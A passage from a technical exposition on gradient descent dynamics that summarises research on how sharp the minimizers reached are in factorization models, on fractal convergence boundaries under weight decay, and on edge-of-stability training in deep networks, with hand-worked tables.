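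The proof starts with a small patch around a stable minimizer with the desired sharpness. Every run from this patch converges to a nearby point, because the residual shrinks geometrically and the sharpness barely changes in the meantime. By the backward construction from the previous section, some point in the chosen region reaches the patch after finitely many steps. Each gradient descent step is continuous, so all points in a small ball of positive volume around that point also reach the patch.

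This result determines which endpoints are possible, but not how likely each one is. Liang and Montúfar conclude that the best prediction for the final sharpness is the entire interval, but that holds only if the prediction must never be wrong. Their proof follows a single backward path, so it gives no useful lower bound on the probability that the final sharpness falls in a given range.

### The simulation

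Liang and Montúfar illustrate the theorem with 640,000 evenly spaced starts in a small square, with u between −0.9 and −0.6 and v between −4.55 and −4.25. They set y = 1 and η = 0.2, ran gradient descent for up to 250 steps, and plotted histograms of the final squared norm, the final imbalance and the number of steps needed to bring the loss below 10⁻⁸. All three varied widely.

The figure's caption gives the loss as (uv − 1)², without the factor ½. With that loss and η = 0.2, the whole square would lie outside the convergence boundary, and almost every run would diverge. With the factor ½, the boundary passes through the square, about 70 percent of the starts lie inside the boundary, and the sharpness can range from 2 to 10.

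The number of steps a run takes depends on where it ends, so it is not independent evidence of unpredictability. Near a minimizer of sharpness s, each step multiplies the residual by 1 − 0.2s, which is 0.6 at s = 2, zero at s = 5 and −0.9 at s = 9.5. Reducing a residual of 1 to the stopping level takes about 17 steps at s = 2 and about 84 at s = 9.5. At s = 9.9 it would take about 440, which exceeds the simulation's limit, so the histograms are least informative at the threshold.

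Gradient flow from the same starts would end at a sharpness between 17.4 and 20.4, because it preserves the imbalance. Gradient descent cannot settle at that sharpness from a typical start. In this experiment, every typical run that converges therefore ends at a much flatter minimizer than gradient flow would reach, though how much flatter is hard to predict.

### Counting endpoints on a coarse grid

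A coarser grid of 30 evenly spaced points on the same square gives a rough idea of the density. The final sharpness values below come from iterating the paper's two-variable map by hand from each point, and are not in the paper itself. Nine of the points lie outside the boundary and diverge, so the table shows the other 21.

| v | u = −0.65 | u = −0.75 | u = −0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.265 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
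| −4.295 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| −4.325 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| −4.355 | 2.0 | 8.6 | 2.3 |
| −4.385 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| −4.415 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| −4.445 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 2.1 |

The endpoints cover most of the range but cluster at its flat end. Whether this counts as uneven depends on the reference measure:

| | Sharpness below 3 | Sharpness below 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The 21 endpoints | 38% | 71% |
| Sharpness spread evenly | 13% | 50% |
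| Norm spread evenly | 18% | 59% |
| Length along the curve spread evenly | 32% | 68% |
| Area of a thin low-loss band spread evenly | 42% | 77% |

If the 21 endpoints were spread evenly in sharpness, two or three would have a sharpness below 3, but eight do. An even spread by length or by band area fits about as well as we could expect from so small a sample.

The fit with length does not hold for y = 0, where the minimizers are the two coordinate axes. With η = 1, the stable minimizers have sharpness between 0 and 2, and an even spread by length would put half of the endpoints at sharpness below 0.5. One test uses 19 starts with u² + v² = 3.8, for which η is 95 percent of the critical step size, and with products uv spaced evenly from 0.05 to 1.85. Iterating the map from these starts puts 15 endpoints below 0.5. The median sharpness of all 19 endpoints is 0.20, whereas gradient flow from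 the same starts would give a median of 3.3.

These are small samples from two particular sets of starts, but they show that the minima reached can span a wide range of flatness even when runs tend strongly towards flat ones. This happens at step sizes where no simple rule predicts the flatness reached from an individual start.

### How folding creates peaks

The map itself explains much of this pattern. As before, z = η(uᵀv − y) is the scaled residual, w = η(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²) the scaled squared norm, and μ = ηy. One step multiplies a small area around the point (z, w) by the absolute value of

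J = (1 − z²)(1 − w − 3z² − 2μz).

Where a step stretches an area, it thins out the runs passing through, and where it compresses an area, it crowds them together. The density after a step is therefore a sum over predecessors:

new density at a point = Σ (old density at a predecessor) / |J at that predecessor|.

Near the boundary, each point has three predecessors, which can contribute very unequally to the new density. For y = 0, the boundary point with z = 0 has predecessors at z = 0, √3 and −√3, where |J| is 3, 24 and 24. If the old density is the same at all three, the first contributes eight times as much as either of the others. After n steps, the density at a point is a sum over up to 3ⁿ predecessors, with each contribution divided by the stretching along its path. The endpoints would be uniformly distributed only if this sum were the same at every point, and nothing in the map guarantees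 this.

The factor 1 − z² also explains why the peak is at the flat end. This factor is zero at z = 1 and z = −1, where a step moves every start onto one of the balanced lines u = v and u = −v. Runs that come close to these values of z lose nearly all their imbalance. For y = 0, they cannot regain it once w is below 2√2, which happens before they reach a stable minimizer.

### Uneven visits on the boundary

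On the boundary, we can calculate the density exactly because the residual follows the map z → z³ − 3z, which triples the angle θ if we write z = 2 cos θ. Suppose many runs start with z spread evenly between −2 and 2, so the density is 0.25 everywhere. After one step, the density falls to 0.167 at z = 0 and grows without bound near z = ±2. The peaks at the ends come from the folds at z = ±1, where the slope of the map is zero. For example, the map sends the interval from −1.1 to −0.9, which has length 0.2, into an interval of length about 0.03 just below z = 2.

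One density does survive each step unchanged:

1 / (π√(4 − z²)).

If z = 2cos φ and the angle φ is spread evenly, then z has this density, and tripling φ leaves it evenly spread. Liang and Montúfar prove a related fact: a change of variable turns the boundary map into a zigzag of straight lines with slopes 3 and −3, and this zigzag map preserves the uniform density.

A typical run on the boundary has |z| above 1.8 in about 29 percent of its steps and below 0.2 in about 6 percent. A uniform density would give 10 percent in each case. So even the most thoroughly mixed motion in this problem is far from uniform in z.

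These percentages describe the iterates of a run that stays on the boundary forever, not the distribution of endpoints. A run that converges leaves the boundary, and its final sharpness depends on where it leaves and on the steps that follow.

### Thinning out below the threshold

The stability threshold cuts off the support at 2/η, and the density also falls towards zero as it approaches the threshold. A short calculation for y = 0 shows this. Write w = 2 + e, so that e measures the distance from the threshold. When e and z are small, one step lowers e by about 2z² and multiplies z² by about 1 + 2e − 2z². To leading order, the quantity

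z² + e²/2

stays constant. A run that starts slightly above the threshold therefore oscillates more widely at first, drifts down through the threshold, and comes to rest about as far below it as it began above.

The starts that end within a distance r below the threshold fill an ellipse around the point z = 0, e = 0, with an area proportional to r². If runs arrive in this neighbourhood with a bounded density, halving r divides the share of runs that end within r of the threshold by four, whereas a uniform density of sharpness would only halve it. In the two samples above, no endpoint comes very close to the threshold. The sharpest has sharpness 8.6 when the threshold is 10, and 1.6 when the threshold is 2.

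Theorem 2 still guarantees that some starts end between 9.99 and 10. The calculation suggests that they are rare.

### Directions that never change

When u and v are vectors, the spread is also uneven because u + v and u − v keep their directions throughout a run, up to a change of sign.

The minimizers with uᵀv = y form a surface of dimension 2d − 1, where d is the number of entries in each vector. From one start, gradient descent can reach only a few curves on that surface, whatever the step size. Starts in a small ball lead to endpoints in a thin tube around those curves. For example, if d = 10 and the starting values of u + v and u − v each point within 0.1 radians (about six degrees) of a given direction, the endpoints occupy less than one part in 10¹⁹ of all possible pairs of directions, even allowing for changes of sign.

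Liang and Montúfar use the same property to prove that, for d ≥ 2, a small patch of the boundary does not spread over the whole boundary, however long the runs last. Mixing happens only in z and w.

This source of unevenness disappears if the distribution of starts has no preferred direction. When all entries of u and v are drawn independently from the same normal distribution around zero, the directions of u + v and u − v are independent and uniformly distributed, and gradient descent preserves that uniformity. Their lengths are still unevenly distributed for the other reasons above.

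Choosing the right starting points can also make the endpoints uniform. If the starting points are spread uniformly over a set of stable minimizers, gradient descent leaves them where they are, because the gradient there is zero. The open question of whether the endpoint distribution is ever uniform is therefore interesting only for starting distributions that were not chosen to make it uniform, such as a normal distribution or one over a small ball.

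For larger factorization problems, it can be hard to prove even that a run settles at a single point. *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (2026) proves that, for an approximate version of gradient descent, almost every run approaches the set of global minimizers. In higher dimensions, its argument shows that the distance to this set goes to zero, but not that the run settles at one point in it.

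### How close is close enough?

For y = 0, the gap 4 − w between a run and the boundary grows by a factor of 1 + z² per step, and the invariant density gives the average growth. With z = 2cos φ, the factor is 1 + 4cos²φ = 3 + 2cos 2φ, and its geometric mean over all angles is

(3 + √5)/2 ≈ 2.62.

In the same step, an error in the angle grows by a factor of 3. A start with a gap ten times smaller stays near the boundary for about 2.4 more steps, and the error grows about fourteenfold in those steps. So each time the gap shrinks tenfold, the start must be specified about fourteen times as precisely.

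In terms of the step size, the gap is 4(1 − η/η*), where η* is the critical step size for the given start. At 99 percent of η*, the gap is 0.04, a typical run leaves after three or four steps, and an initial error grows about fortyfold. Three decimal places of the start are usually enough to predict the endpoint fairly well. In this model, rounding error in double-precision arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits, makes the endpoint unpredictable only in the extremely thin layer where the gap is below about 10⁻¹⁴.

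The two growth rates also affect how much the distribution of endpoints depends on the region of starts. Suppose a small patch at the boundary has width ε, with gaps of about the same size. The width grows by a factor of 3 per step, and the patch covers the whole boundary once its width reaches order one. The gaps grow almost as fast and by then are roughly ε^0.12. For ε = 10⁻⁸ that is about 0.1, so the runs have only just finished spreading out when they start to leave.

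For regions of a realistic size, then, the endpoints should still depend partly on where the region was. In the grid above, the sharpness in the column for u = −0.65 falls steadily from 4.6 to 2.0 and then climbs to 8.4, so the result from one start still helps predict the results from its neighbours. Only for much smaller regions would the runs have time to lose the influence of their starting points before leaving. The endpoint distribution might then approach the same shape everywhere along the boundary. The growth rates suggest this but don't prove it. If it is true, the distribution of final sharpness would be predictable even where individual endpoints are hardest to predict.

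### Runs that never settle

Physicists and mathematicians often describe a chaotic system by the long-run statistics of its motion. Kong and Tao describe gradient descent this way in *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent*, but they study a setting where the runs never converge.

Their loss is the sum of a smooth large-scale function f₀ and a fine ripple. The ripple is very shallow, but its slopes are as steep as those of f₀. They consider step sizes that are small compared with the features of f₀ and too large to resolve the ripple. Each step then jumps to an essentially arbitrary position on some ripple, and the slope there acts like a random kick. Kong and Tao compare gradient descent with a process in which the kicks really are random, with variance σ² in every direction. If f₀ is strongly convex and smooth and η is small enough, this process forgets its start exponentially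 fast and settles into a unique distribution, which is close to the Gibbs density

constant × exp(−2f₀(x)/(ησ²)).

The iterates cluster around the minimum of f₀, and they spread out more when the step size is larger.

One of their examples uses f₀ = x⁴/4, the ripple ε sin(x/ε) with ε = 10⁻⁶, and η = 0.1. The ripple's slope is a cosine with variance ½, so the Gibbs density is proportional to exp(−10x⁴) and has a standard deviation of about 0.33. In their simulation, a single long run and a large set of separate runs both approached this distribution. By their formula for error growth, each step multiplies a small error by about η/(2ε) = 50,000. The corresponding factor on the boundary of the factorization problem is 3.

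Kong and Tao prove a conditional link between deterministic gradient descent and the random process. If gradient descent has smoothly spread long-run distributions, and these approach a limit as the ripple becomes finer, then the limit is also a long-run distribution of the random process. They construct examples where the first condition fails and a fixed point is the only possibility. They show numerically, but do not prove, that gradient descent converges to the distribution. They also trained a network with 16 hidden units on measurements of airfoil noise, using all the data at each step. With η = 0.02 the loss and the weights kept fluctuating, while with η = 0.0005 the run converged to a local minimum.

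In the factorization problem, each typical run inside the boundary converges, so the randomness comes only from the choice of start. A single run therefore gives one endpoint, whereas one long run in Kong and Tao's setting shows the whole distribution. Their distribution can also be independent of the start. In the factorization problem, the endpoints depend on which starts are sampled, and in the vector case the vectors always keep their directions.

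A Gibbs formula would not settle the question of uniformity by itself either. Its density depends only on the loss, so it is the same at every point on the curve uv = y. Near zero temperature, it would put more probability around flat minimizers only because the low-loss band is wider there. This weighting is the band-area measure in the table above. The 21 endpoints happen to fit that measure, but no theorem connects it with gradient descent on this loss.

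*A dynamical systems view of training generative models and the memorization phenomenon* (2026) discusses a result on SGD with a constant step size that has a similar limitation. In the long run, SGD visits each connected set of critical points with a frequency that follows a Boltzmann–Gibbs law, with the step size as the temperature. The law gives the relative frequencies of whole connected sets. Each branch of the curve uv = 1 is a single connected set, so the law does not determine whether SGD favors the flat or sharp minimizers along it.

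## Weight decay: two possible endpoints and a fractal boundary

Weight decay adds a penalty on large parameters to the loss. For scalar factorization the penalized loss is

L(u, v) = ½(uᵀv − y)² + (λ/2)(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²).

Here λ is the strength of the penalty, a positive number, and no longer an eigenvalue of the Hessian.

The penalty shrinks the unbounded set of minimizers to a bounded one. For a given product p = uᵀv, the sum ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² is at least 2|p|, with equality only when u = v or u = −v, so the lowest loss with that product is ½(p − y)² + λ|p|. If y is larger than λ, this is smallest at p = y − λ, and the minimizers are the points with u = v and ‖u‖² = y − λ. When u and v are numbers, there are only two such points. For y = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, they are (0.548, 0.548) and (−0.548, −0.548). If y is less than −λ, the minimizers instead have u = −v and ‖u‖² = |y| − λ. If λ is at least |y|,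 the origin is the only minimizer.

All minimizers of the penalized loss have the same product, norm and sharpness, and all are perfectly balanced. Weight decay therefore removes the unpredictability described in the previous two sections, at least for runs that converge fully. Full convergence can take a long time because the imbalance shrinks slowly once r = uᵀv − y is small. Each step multiplies the imbalance by (1 − ηλ)² − η²r², which is then about 1 − 2ηλ. With η = 0.2 and λ = 0.001, halving the imbalance takes about 1,700 steps, so a run that stops earlier can still be far from balanced.

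### Closest or farthest

With the penalty, one step of gradient descent gives

new (u + v) = (1 − ηλ − ηr)(u + v)

new (u − v) = (1 − ηλ + ηr)(u − v).

Suppose y is larger than λ. In a run that converges to a minimizer, u − v shrinks to zero, while u + v keeps its direction up to a change of sign and approaches a fixed length. Each start therefore has only two possible endpoints, even when u and v are vectors and the minimizers form a sphere. The run ends at the minimizer closest to the start if u + v reverses an even number of times, and at the farthest one if it reverses an odd number of times. u + v reverses at each step where ηr exceeds 1 − ηλ.

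In Theorem 5, Liang and Montúfar give step sizes that guarantee each outcome. Let Q = S + √(S² − 16yr), the quantity from their critical-step formula, with S = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² and r taken at the start. For almost all starts, gradient descent converges to

- a global minimizer if η < 8/(Q + 4λ);
- the closest global minimizer if η < 4/(Q + 4λ).

The theorem also requires η to be at most 1/(|y| + λ) and at most 1/(2λ). Under these conditions, the bound 8/(Q + 4λ) guarantees convergence, but some starts still converge at larger step sizes. Without the penalty, 8/Q was the exact limit for a given start.

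Starts with u = v show how the choice between the two minimizers becomes unpredictable. For y = 0.5, λ = 0.2 and η = 1, each step replaces u with (1.3 − u²)u. A short calculation gives the following bands:

| Starting value of u = v | Reversals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.140 | 0 | Closest minimizer |
| 1.140 to 1.445 | 1 | Farthest minimizer |
| 1.445 to 1.504 | 2 | Closest minimizer |
| 1.504 to 1.514 | 3 | Farthest minimizer |
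| 1.514 to 1.517 | 4 or more | Alternates in ever thinner bands |
| Above 1.517 | | Diverges |

Both guarantees are exact on this line. The first ends at 1.517 and the second at 1.140. From the third band on, each band is between one-sixth and one-fifth as wide as the one before it, so any interval ending at the limit contains infinitely many bands of both kinds.

Theorem 4 extends this beyond the balanced line. Under the same two limits on η, the convergence boundary contains infinitely many points that have, arbitrarily close to them, both starts that reach the closest minimizer and starts that reach the farthest. The minimizers are stable here, so each such start has a small neighbourhood that leads to the same kind of endpoint. These runs are therefore not exceptional cases, unlike the runs to very sharp minimizers in Theorem 1.

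Liang and Montúfar conclude that weight decay makes gradient descent more sensitive to its starting point. This matters more for whether a run converges at all than for which minimizer it reaches, because the two possible minimizers differ only in sign and the model computes the same function at both.

### From one spike to many

To see why the penalty roughens the smooth convergence boundary, take y = 0, where the origin is the only minimizer, and set η = 1 and λ = 0.2. A start at (5, 0) lies far outside the boundary without the penalty, u² + v² = 4. The product uv stays zero, so each step multiplies u by 0.8 and the run converges to the origin.

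Starts very close to the axis also converge. From (5, 0.0000002), the product grows in size from 0.000001 to about 0.03 in six steps. By then u has shrunk to 1.3, where the growth stops, and the run converges. From (5, 0.001), the product becomes large before u has shrunk enough, and the run diverges. The starts that converge therefore form a thin spike along the axis. For y = 0, Theorem 4 states that almost every start converges if

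|uᵀv| < a exp(−b(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²))

for suitable positive constants a and b. The spike extends to infinity but becomes exponentially thin.

The folding described earlier then copies the spike. In the plane of uᵀv and ‖u‖² + ‖v‖², three sets of starting points enter the spike after one step, and each set has its own predecessors. Liang and Montúfar attribute the spiky boundary in their simulations to this repetition. In simulations with y = 0.8, the spikes were barely visible at λ = 0.01 and widened as λ increased.

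They prove one part of this picture, that the boundary has self-similarity of degree three. This means that the boundary in the two-number plane is the union of three copies of itself that overlap very little. Each copy may be bent and stretched, as long as the deformation is continuous and reversible. When u and v are numbers, the boundary in the original (u, v) plane consists of four copies of the one in the two-number plane.

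Before studying this boundary, Liang and Montúfar add the starts that end at the saddle to the convergence region. In the table, these starts lie exactly between two bands, such as u = v = 1.140, which the first step sends to the origin. Runs that start on either side of them converge, so they do not mark the edge of convergence.

A boundary can be self-similar in this sense without being rough. A straight line segment is self-similar because we can cut it into three shorter segments. The smooth boundary of the problem without weight decay is too, because angle tripling stretches each of three pieces over the whole boundary. The evidence for roughness comes from the spike theorem, which covers only y = 0, and from simulations with other targets.

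### What a dimension of 1.249 means

The box-counting dimension measures how rough the boundary is. The dimension is D if the number of boxes of side ε needed to cover the boundary grows like ε^(−D) as ε shrinks. A smooth curve has D = 1, so making the boxes ten times smaller increases the number needed tenfold. Liang and Montúfar estimate D = 1.249 for the boundary in the two-number plane, so the number increases about 17.7-fold instead.

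They obtained this estimate by fitting a line to the logarithms of the counts at a single setting, for box widths from 1/4 to 1/256 of the plotted region, a 64-fold range. The figure's caption gives the target as y = 0.5, while the description of the experiment gives y = 1, which would violate the theorem's conditions at η = 1 and λ = 0.2. The estimate supports a dimension somewhat above 1, but the third decimal place means little, and the dimension could vary with λ.

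A rough boundary limits how much a more precise measurement of the start helps. If the error in the start is ε, the doubtful starts are those within about ε of the boundary. Covering them takes roughly ε^(−1.249) boxes, each of area ε², so their total area is proportional to

ε^(2 − 1.249) = ε^0.751.

The power 0.751 is the uncertainty exponent, which Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) introduced and related to the fractal dimension of the boundaries between basins. Since 10^0.751 is about 5.6, measuring the starting point ten times as precisely makes wrong predictions about 5.6 times rarer, compared with ten times rarer for a smooth boundary, where the exponent is 1. Making them ten times rarer at the fractal boundary would require about 21 times the precision.

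The same exponent applies when u and v are vectors, because each point of the plane then represents a smooth surface of starts, which adds the same amount to the dimensions of the space and the boundary. But the exponent concerns only whether a run converges. Liang and Montúfar don't estimate one for the choice between the closest and the farthest minimizer. It also doesn't give the number of doubtful starts, only how fast that number falls. *Classifying basins of attraction using the basin entropy* (2022) also cautions that the exponent misses relevant features of a boundary.

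### Fractal borders between training settings

*The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2024) had already found a fractal boundary in neural networks, but by varying the training settings while keeping the starting weights fixed. The basic experiment trained a network with 16 hidden units and 272 parameters on 272 random examples, using full-batch gradient descent with a separate step size for each of the two layers. In a plot of training success and failure on a grid of the two step sizes, repeatedly doubling the magnification revealed new detail over more than ten orders of magnitude.

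Sohl-Dickstein found the same in all six conditions tested, including random batches, a single training example and a purely linear network. In one condition, the grid varied the average starting weight and a common step size, and this condition is the closest to the plots by Liang and Montúfar. Torkamandi (2025), in *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, gives the range of Sohl-Dickstein's estimated dimensions as 1.17 to 1.98. Some stretches of the border must be smooth, however, because when the step size of the input layer is tiny, only the output layer learns and training reduces to linear regression.

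None of these experiments used weight decay, so the penalty is not necessary for a fractal border. The linear network is itself a factorization model, but scalar factorization without a penalty has a single critical step size for almost every start. The linear network also has matrix weights, random inputs and two separate step sizes, and the experiments do not show which of these differences creates the fractal.

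Much simpler losses can also produce a fractal boundary. Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, added a cosine ripple to x² and tested up to four billion step sizes between 0 and 1.5 from the same starting point. The boundary between bounded and divergent runs was fractal, but only when the ripple was strong enough to make the loss non-convex. Non-convexity does not guarantee a fractal boundary, though, since ½(uᵀv − y)² is non-convex and has a smooth convergence boundary.

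Torkamandi extended the search to a transformer with 95,973 parameters, trained to predict Shakespeare's text character by character. The optimizer was Adam, which adapts the step size of each parameter. The border's estimated dimension ranged from 1.54 to 1.98. A value near 2 means that the border almost fills the area, as random speckle would. Torkamandi counted a run as converged only if its final loss fell below a fixed cutoff, so parts of this border may separate good runs from mediocre ones that did not diverge.

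All three studies examine whether training succeeds, and none records which solution it reaches. Sohl-Dickstein notes that a border can also separate runs that converge to different solutions, as in Newton fractals, where Newton's method reaches different roots of an equation from different starts. Crossing such a border may not change the final loss, in which case only comparing the trained parameters would reveal it. A rough border between success and failure does not imply that the solution reached near it is unpredictable. In scalar factorization, the final sharpness is unpredictable near the smooth edge that exists without weight decay, but not near the rough edge that weight decay creates.

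### General matrices and three layers

For matrices, the theorems on weight decay hold only for the special orthogonal starts described earlier. From general starts, the convergence boundary is already uneven without weight decay, as the simulations with 5 × 4 matrices showed. For a rank-one target matrix, however, *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* proves that almost every start inside an explicit ellipsoid converges to a global minimizer, provided η is below 1 divided by the target's nonzero singular value. The result doesn't establish how far the convergence region extends beyond the ellipsoid.

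Liang and Montúfar also simulated weight decay from general starts, with λ = 0.5, two 5 × 2 matrices and a diagonal target with entries 0.9 and 0.8. On four random planes through the 20-dimensional space of starts, the boundary looked fractal but less spiky than in the scalar problem. Which minimizer gradient descent reached still depended sensitively on the start.

With three factors, fine structure appears even without a penalty. Liang and Montúfar multiplied three 2 × 2 matrices to match a diagonal target with entries 0.9 and 0.5, and plotted the final squared norm for starting points on two random planes. Starting points near the origin led to minimizers of small norm, while the norm varied erratically for those near the boundary. They did not report an estimated dimension for these plots, so "fractal" here describes only how the images look at one resolution. A later section covers similar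 patterns in ReLU networks.

Adding weight decay to the three-factor problem broke the convergence region into disconnected pieces. Runs in the gaps between these pieces may not all have diverged, because the penalized loss has local minimizers that attract nearby runs and saddles so flat that a run can stay near one for a long time. Some runs may instead have settled at a worse solution or not yet converged when the simulation stopped.

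## Deep networks: does final sharpness follow the step size?

In the factorization models, gradient descent becomes unstable only if it starts close to a sharp minimizer or far from every minimizer. Deep networks usually become unstable even from ordinary starting points. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained many kinds of network with full-batch gradient descent and measured the sharpness during training. While the sharpness was below the threshold 2/η, it kept rising, apart from brief dips, mostly at the beginning. They called this progressive sharpening.

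One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 tanh units and learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. With η = 2/600, the sharpness rose almost throughout training and never reached the threshold of 600. With η = 0.01, it reached the threshold of 200, and the iterates began to jump back and forth along the steepest direction. The jumps grew for about 215 steps before they were large enough to make the loss spike. Training then entered a regime called the edge of stability, in which the sharpness hovered at or just above 200 and the loss fluctuated from step to step but declined over longer periods. Training did not diverge or settle in a much flatter region.

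In VGG, a standard image-recognition network, progressive sharpening raised the sharpness along gradient flow from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To remain stable throughout, gradient descent would need a step size below 0.0009, and training would then take at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, training took 329 steps. Progressive sharpening was weaker in very wide networks, in shallow networks and on easy tasks.

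Progressive sharpening may also explain why the runs by Wu and colleagues at η = 0.1 ended just below the threshold although much flatter minima existed. The sharpness had probably risen until the threshold stopped it. At η = 0.01 their runs ended far below the threshold, as we would expect if the sharpness along gradient flow on that problem never reaches it.

### How oscillation holds the sharpness down

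Two opposing effects keep the sharpness near 2/η, and Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, describe them with two numbers. Let x be the displacement along the steepest direction and y the amount by which the sharpness S exceeds 2/η. At each step,

x → −(1 + ηy)x

y → y + η(α − ½βx²).

Here α = −∇L·∇S measures how strongly a downhill step raises the sharpness, and β = ‖∇S‖² measures how strongly oscillation lowers it. The first line applies the usual multiplier 1 − ηS, with S = 2/η + y. The term ½βx² comes from the cubic term of the loss, which adds ½x²∇S to the gradient. This produces the same drift towards flatness that acts near a surface of minimizers.

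The process has four stages:

1. While x is small, the sharpness rises by ηα per step.
2. Once it passes 2/η, the oscillation grows exponentially.
3. When |x| exceeds √(2α/β), the cubic term outweighs progressive sharpening and the sharpness falls.
4. Below 2/η the oscillation dies out, and the sharpness starts to rise again.

The table shows one cycle, calculated by hand from the two equations with η = 0.01, α = 100 and β = 20,000. The threshold is 200, and the two effects balance at |x| = 0.1.

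| Step | Size of displacement, \|x\| | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 200 |
| 30 | 0.053 | 230 |
| 33 | 0.117 | 231 |
| 36 | 0.259 | 226 |
| 39 | 0.437 | 196 |
| 42 | 0.203 | 152 |
| 44 | 0.051 | 148 |

The sharpness rises slowly and falls quickly because the force that lowers it grows with the square of the displacement. In the networks that Damian and colleagues trained, the cycles shrank, and x and y settled near the balance point after a few cycles.

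Progressive sharpening separates these networks from the two-factor model. In that model, the run from (4, 0.3) ended well below the threshold because gradient flow preserves the imbalance, so it does not push the run back towards sharper minimizers. In a network, α is usually positive while the loss can still fall, so the sharpness returns to 2/η. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function on which the final sharpness is also just below 2/η, and proves this for a large local region of starting points.

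Damian and colleagues conclude that gradient descent at the edge of stability approximately solves the constrained problem of reducing the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. It stays close to projected gradient descent, which takes an ordinary step and then moves to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. They prove this for a limited number of steps, assuming that progressive sharpening continues and that only one Hessian eigenvalue is near the threshold. In practice, several eigenvalues often reach it one after another, and the motion then looks much more chaotic.

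### Predicting the average path

Chaotic oscillation need not make the endpoint unpredictable. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, average it out. The average of x is zero because the displacement keeps changing sign, but the average of x² is some positive number σ². Averaging the gradient therefore removes the oscillation itself and leaves its effect on the sharpness:

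θ′(t) = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S).

The sharpness stays at 2/η only if σ² equals 2α/β, the square of the balance point above. The resulting smooth path is the central flow. If several eigenvalues are at the threshold, a covariance matrix replaces σ². If none are, the central flow reduces to gradient flow.

The derivation is informal, so the evidence for it is numerical. One test trained a vision transformer on a subset of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01. Gradient descent stayed close to the central flow over thousands of steps, while its distance from gradient flow kept growing. The formula for σ² also predicted the size of the oscillations.

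This supports a pointwise implicit bias at the edge of stability. Even with one unstable eigenvalue, the individual jumps are highly sensitive to the start. But the start determines the average path, and following that path predicts approximately where training ends. This prediction takes a lot of computation because it requires solving the equation for the entire run, with the sharpness and its gradient at every point. It also requires that the oscillations affect the path only through their variance. That condition fails near the convergence boundary of the factorization problem, because a single jump there can remove almost all of the imbalance, depending on the iterate's exact position. The central flow also becomes less accurate at larger step sizes and may fail for ReLU networks.

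Self-stabilization explains how the sharpness stays near 2/η once it gets there. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, gives a reason why training should get there at all. Let dₖ be the k-th step and rₖ the curvature of the loss along it, suitably averaged between its two ends. For any smooth loss, the sum over all steps satisfies

Σ ‖dₖ‖² (2/η − rₖ) = 2 × (initial loss − final loss).

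The right-hand side is bounded if the loss has a lower bound. So if the sum of squared step lengths grows without limit during a run, the average curvature along the steps, weighted by squared step length, cannot stay a fixed amount below 2/η.

This result applies to the whole run and can be a poor guide to the endpoint. In the run from (4, 0.3), the loss falls by only 0.02 overall but the steps are long, so by the identity, the weighted average curvature is within 0.03 of the threshold of 13.3. Yet the run ends at a sharpness of 9.76.

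The top eigenvalue can differ noticeably from 2/η. In *The Road Taken*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained a five-layer tanh network on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent at five step sizes. From the smallest step size to the largest, the median sharpness at the edge of stability was 0.90, 1.13, 1.25, 1.48 and 1.62 times 2/η. So a larger step size still led to lower sharpness in this experiment, but less than proportionally. They propose replacing the top eigenvalue with the curvature along each training update. For plain gradient descent this is Litman's rₖ, and its median stayed at or below about 2/η.

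### Flatter, but with a larger norm

A smaller sharpness does not have to come with a smaller norm. Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2026), in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, compared the two at the end of training over a wide range of step sizes. Their basic network had two hidden layers of 200 ReLU units. They trained it with full-batch gradient descent on the first 5,000 images of CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. All runs in a comparison started from the same small weights and stopped at the same training loss, so neither the initial weights nor how well the network fit the data could explain the differences.

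They found a sharp transition at a critical step size of about

η_c = 2/s,

where s is the highest sharpness that gradient flow reaches before its loss falls to the stopping level. Below η_c, the final sharpness and norm were nearly constant and close to those of gradient flow. Above it, the final sharpness fell roughly like 2/η, while the ℓ1 norm of the parameters grew approximately linearly. Some settings showed a temporary dip in the norm just above η_c before the increase began.

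The transition occurs where we would expect from progressive sharpening. Below η_c, the sharpness along gradient flow stays below 2/η until training stops. If training continues to a lower loss, the sharpness rises further, so η_c is lower. Matveev and colleagues saw the same trade-off in convolutional networks, a residual network and a vision transformer. It held with two activation functions, two loss functions and several measures of norm and sharpness.

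In the two-factor model this trade-off cannot occur, because the sharpness at a minimizer is the squared norm. Matveev and colleagues analyse a slightly different model in which the two conflict. Each coefficient is the square of one weight, and there is one training example. With input (1, 2) and target 1, the minimizers satisfy

w₁² + 2w₂² = 1.

The sharpness at a minimizer is 4(w₁² + 4w₂²). If N = w₁² + w₂² is the squared norm, substituting the constraint gives

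sharpness = 12 − 8N.

The minimizers with the smallest squared norm, N = 0.5, use only the second weight and have sharpness 8. The flattest minimizers use only the first weight and have N = 1 and sharpness 4. Gradient flow from small equal weights ends near a minimizer with the smallest norm, which is within the stability limit for η up to 0.25. At η = 0.4, the stability limit is a sharpness of 5, and every stable minimizer has N of at least 0.875.

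Matveev and colleagues treat the step size as a setting that moves training between two implicit biases, since neither bias describes the whole range. Gradient descent tends toward small norms below the critical step size η_c, where sharpness hardly changes with the step size, and toward flat minima above it, where the small-norm description is wrong. The starting point also matters because it determines the gradient-flow solution and therefore η_c.

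### When the curve breaks up

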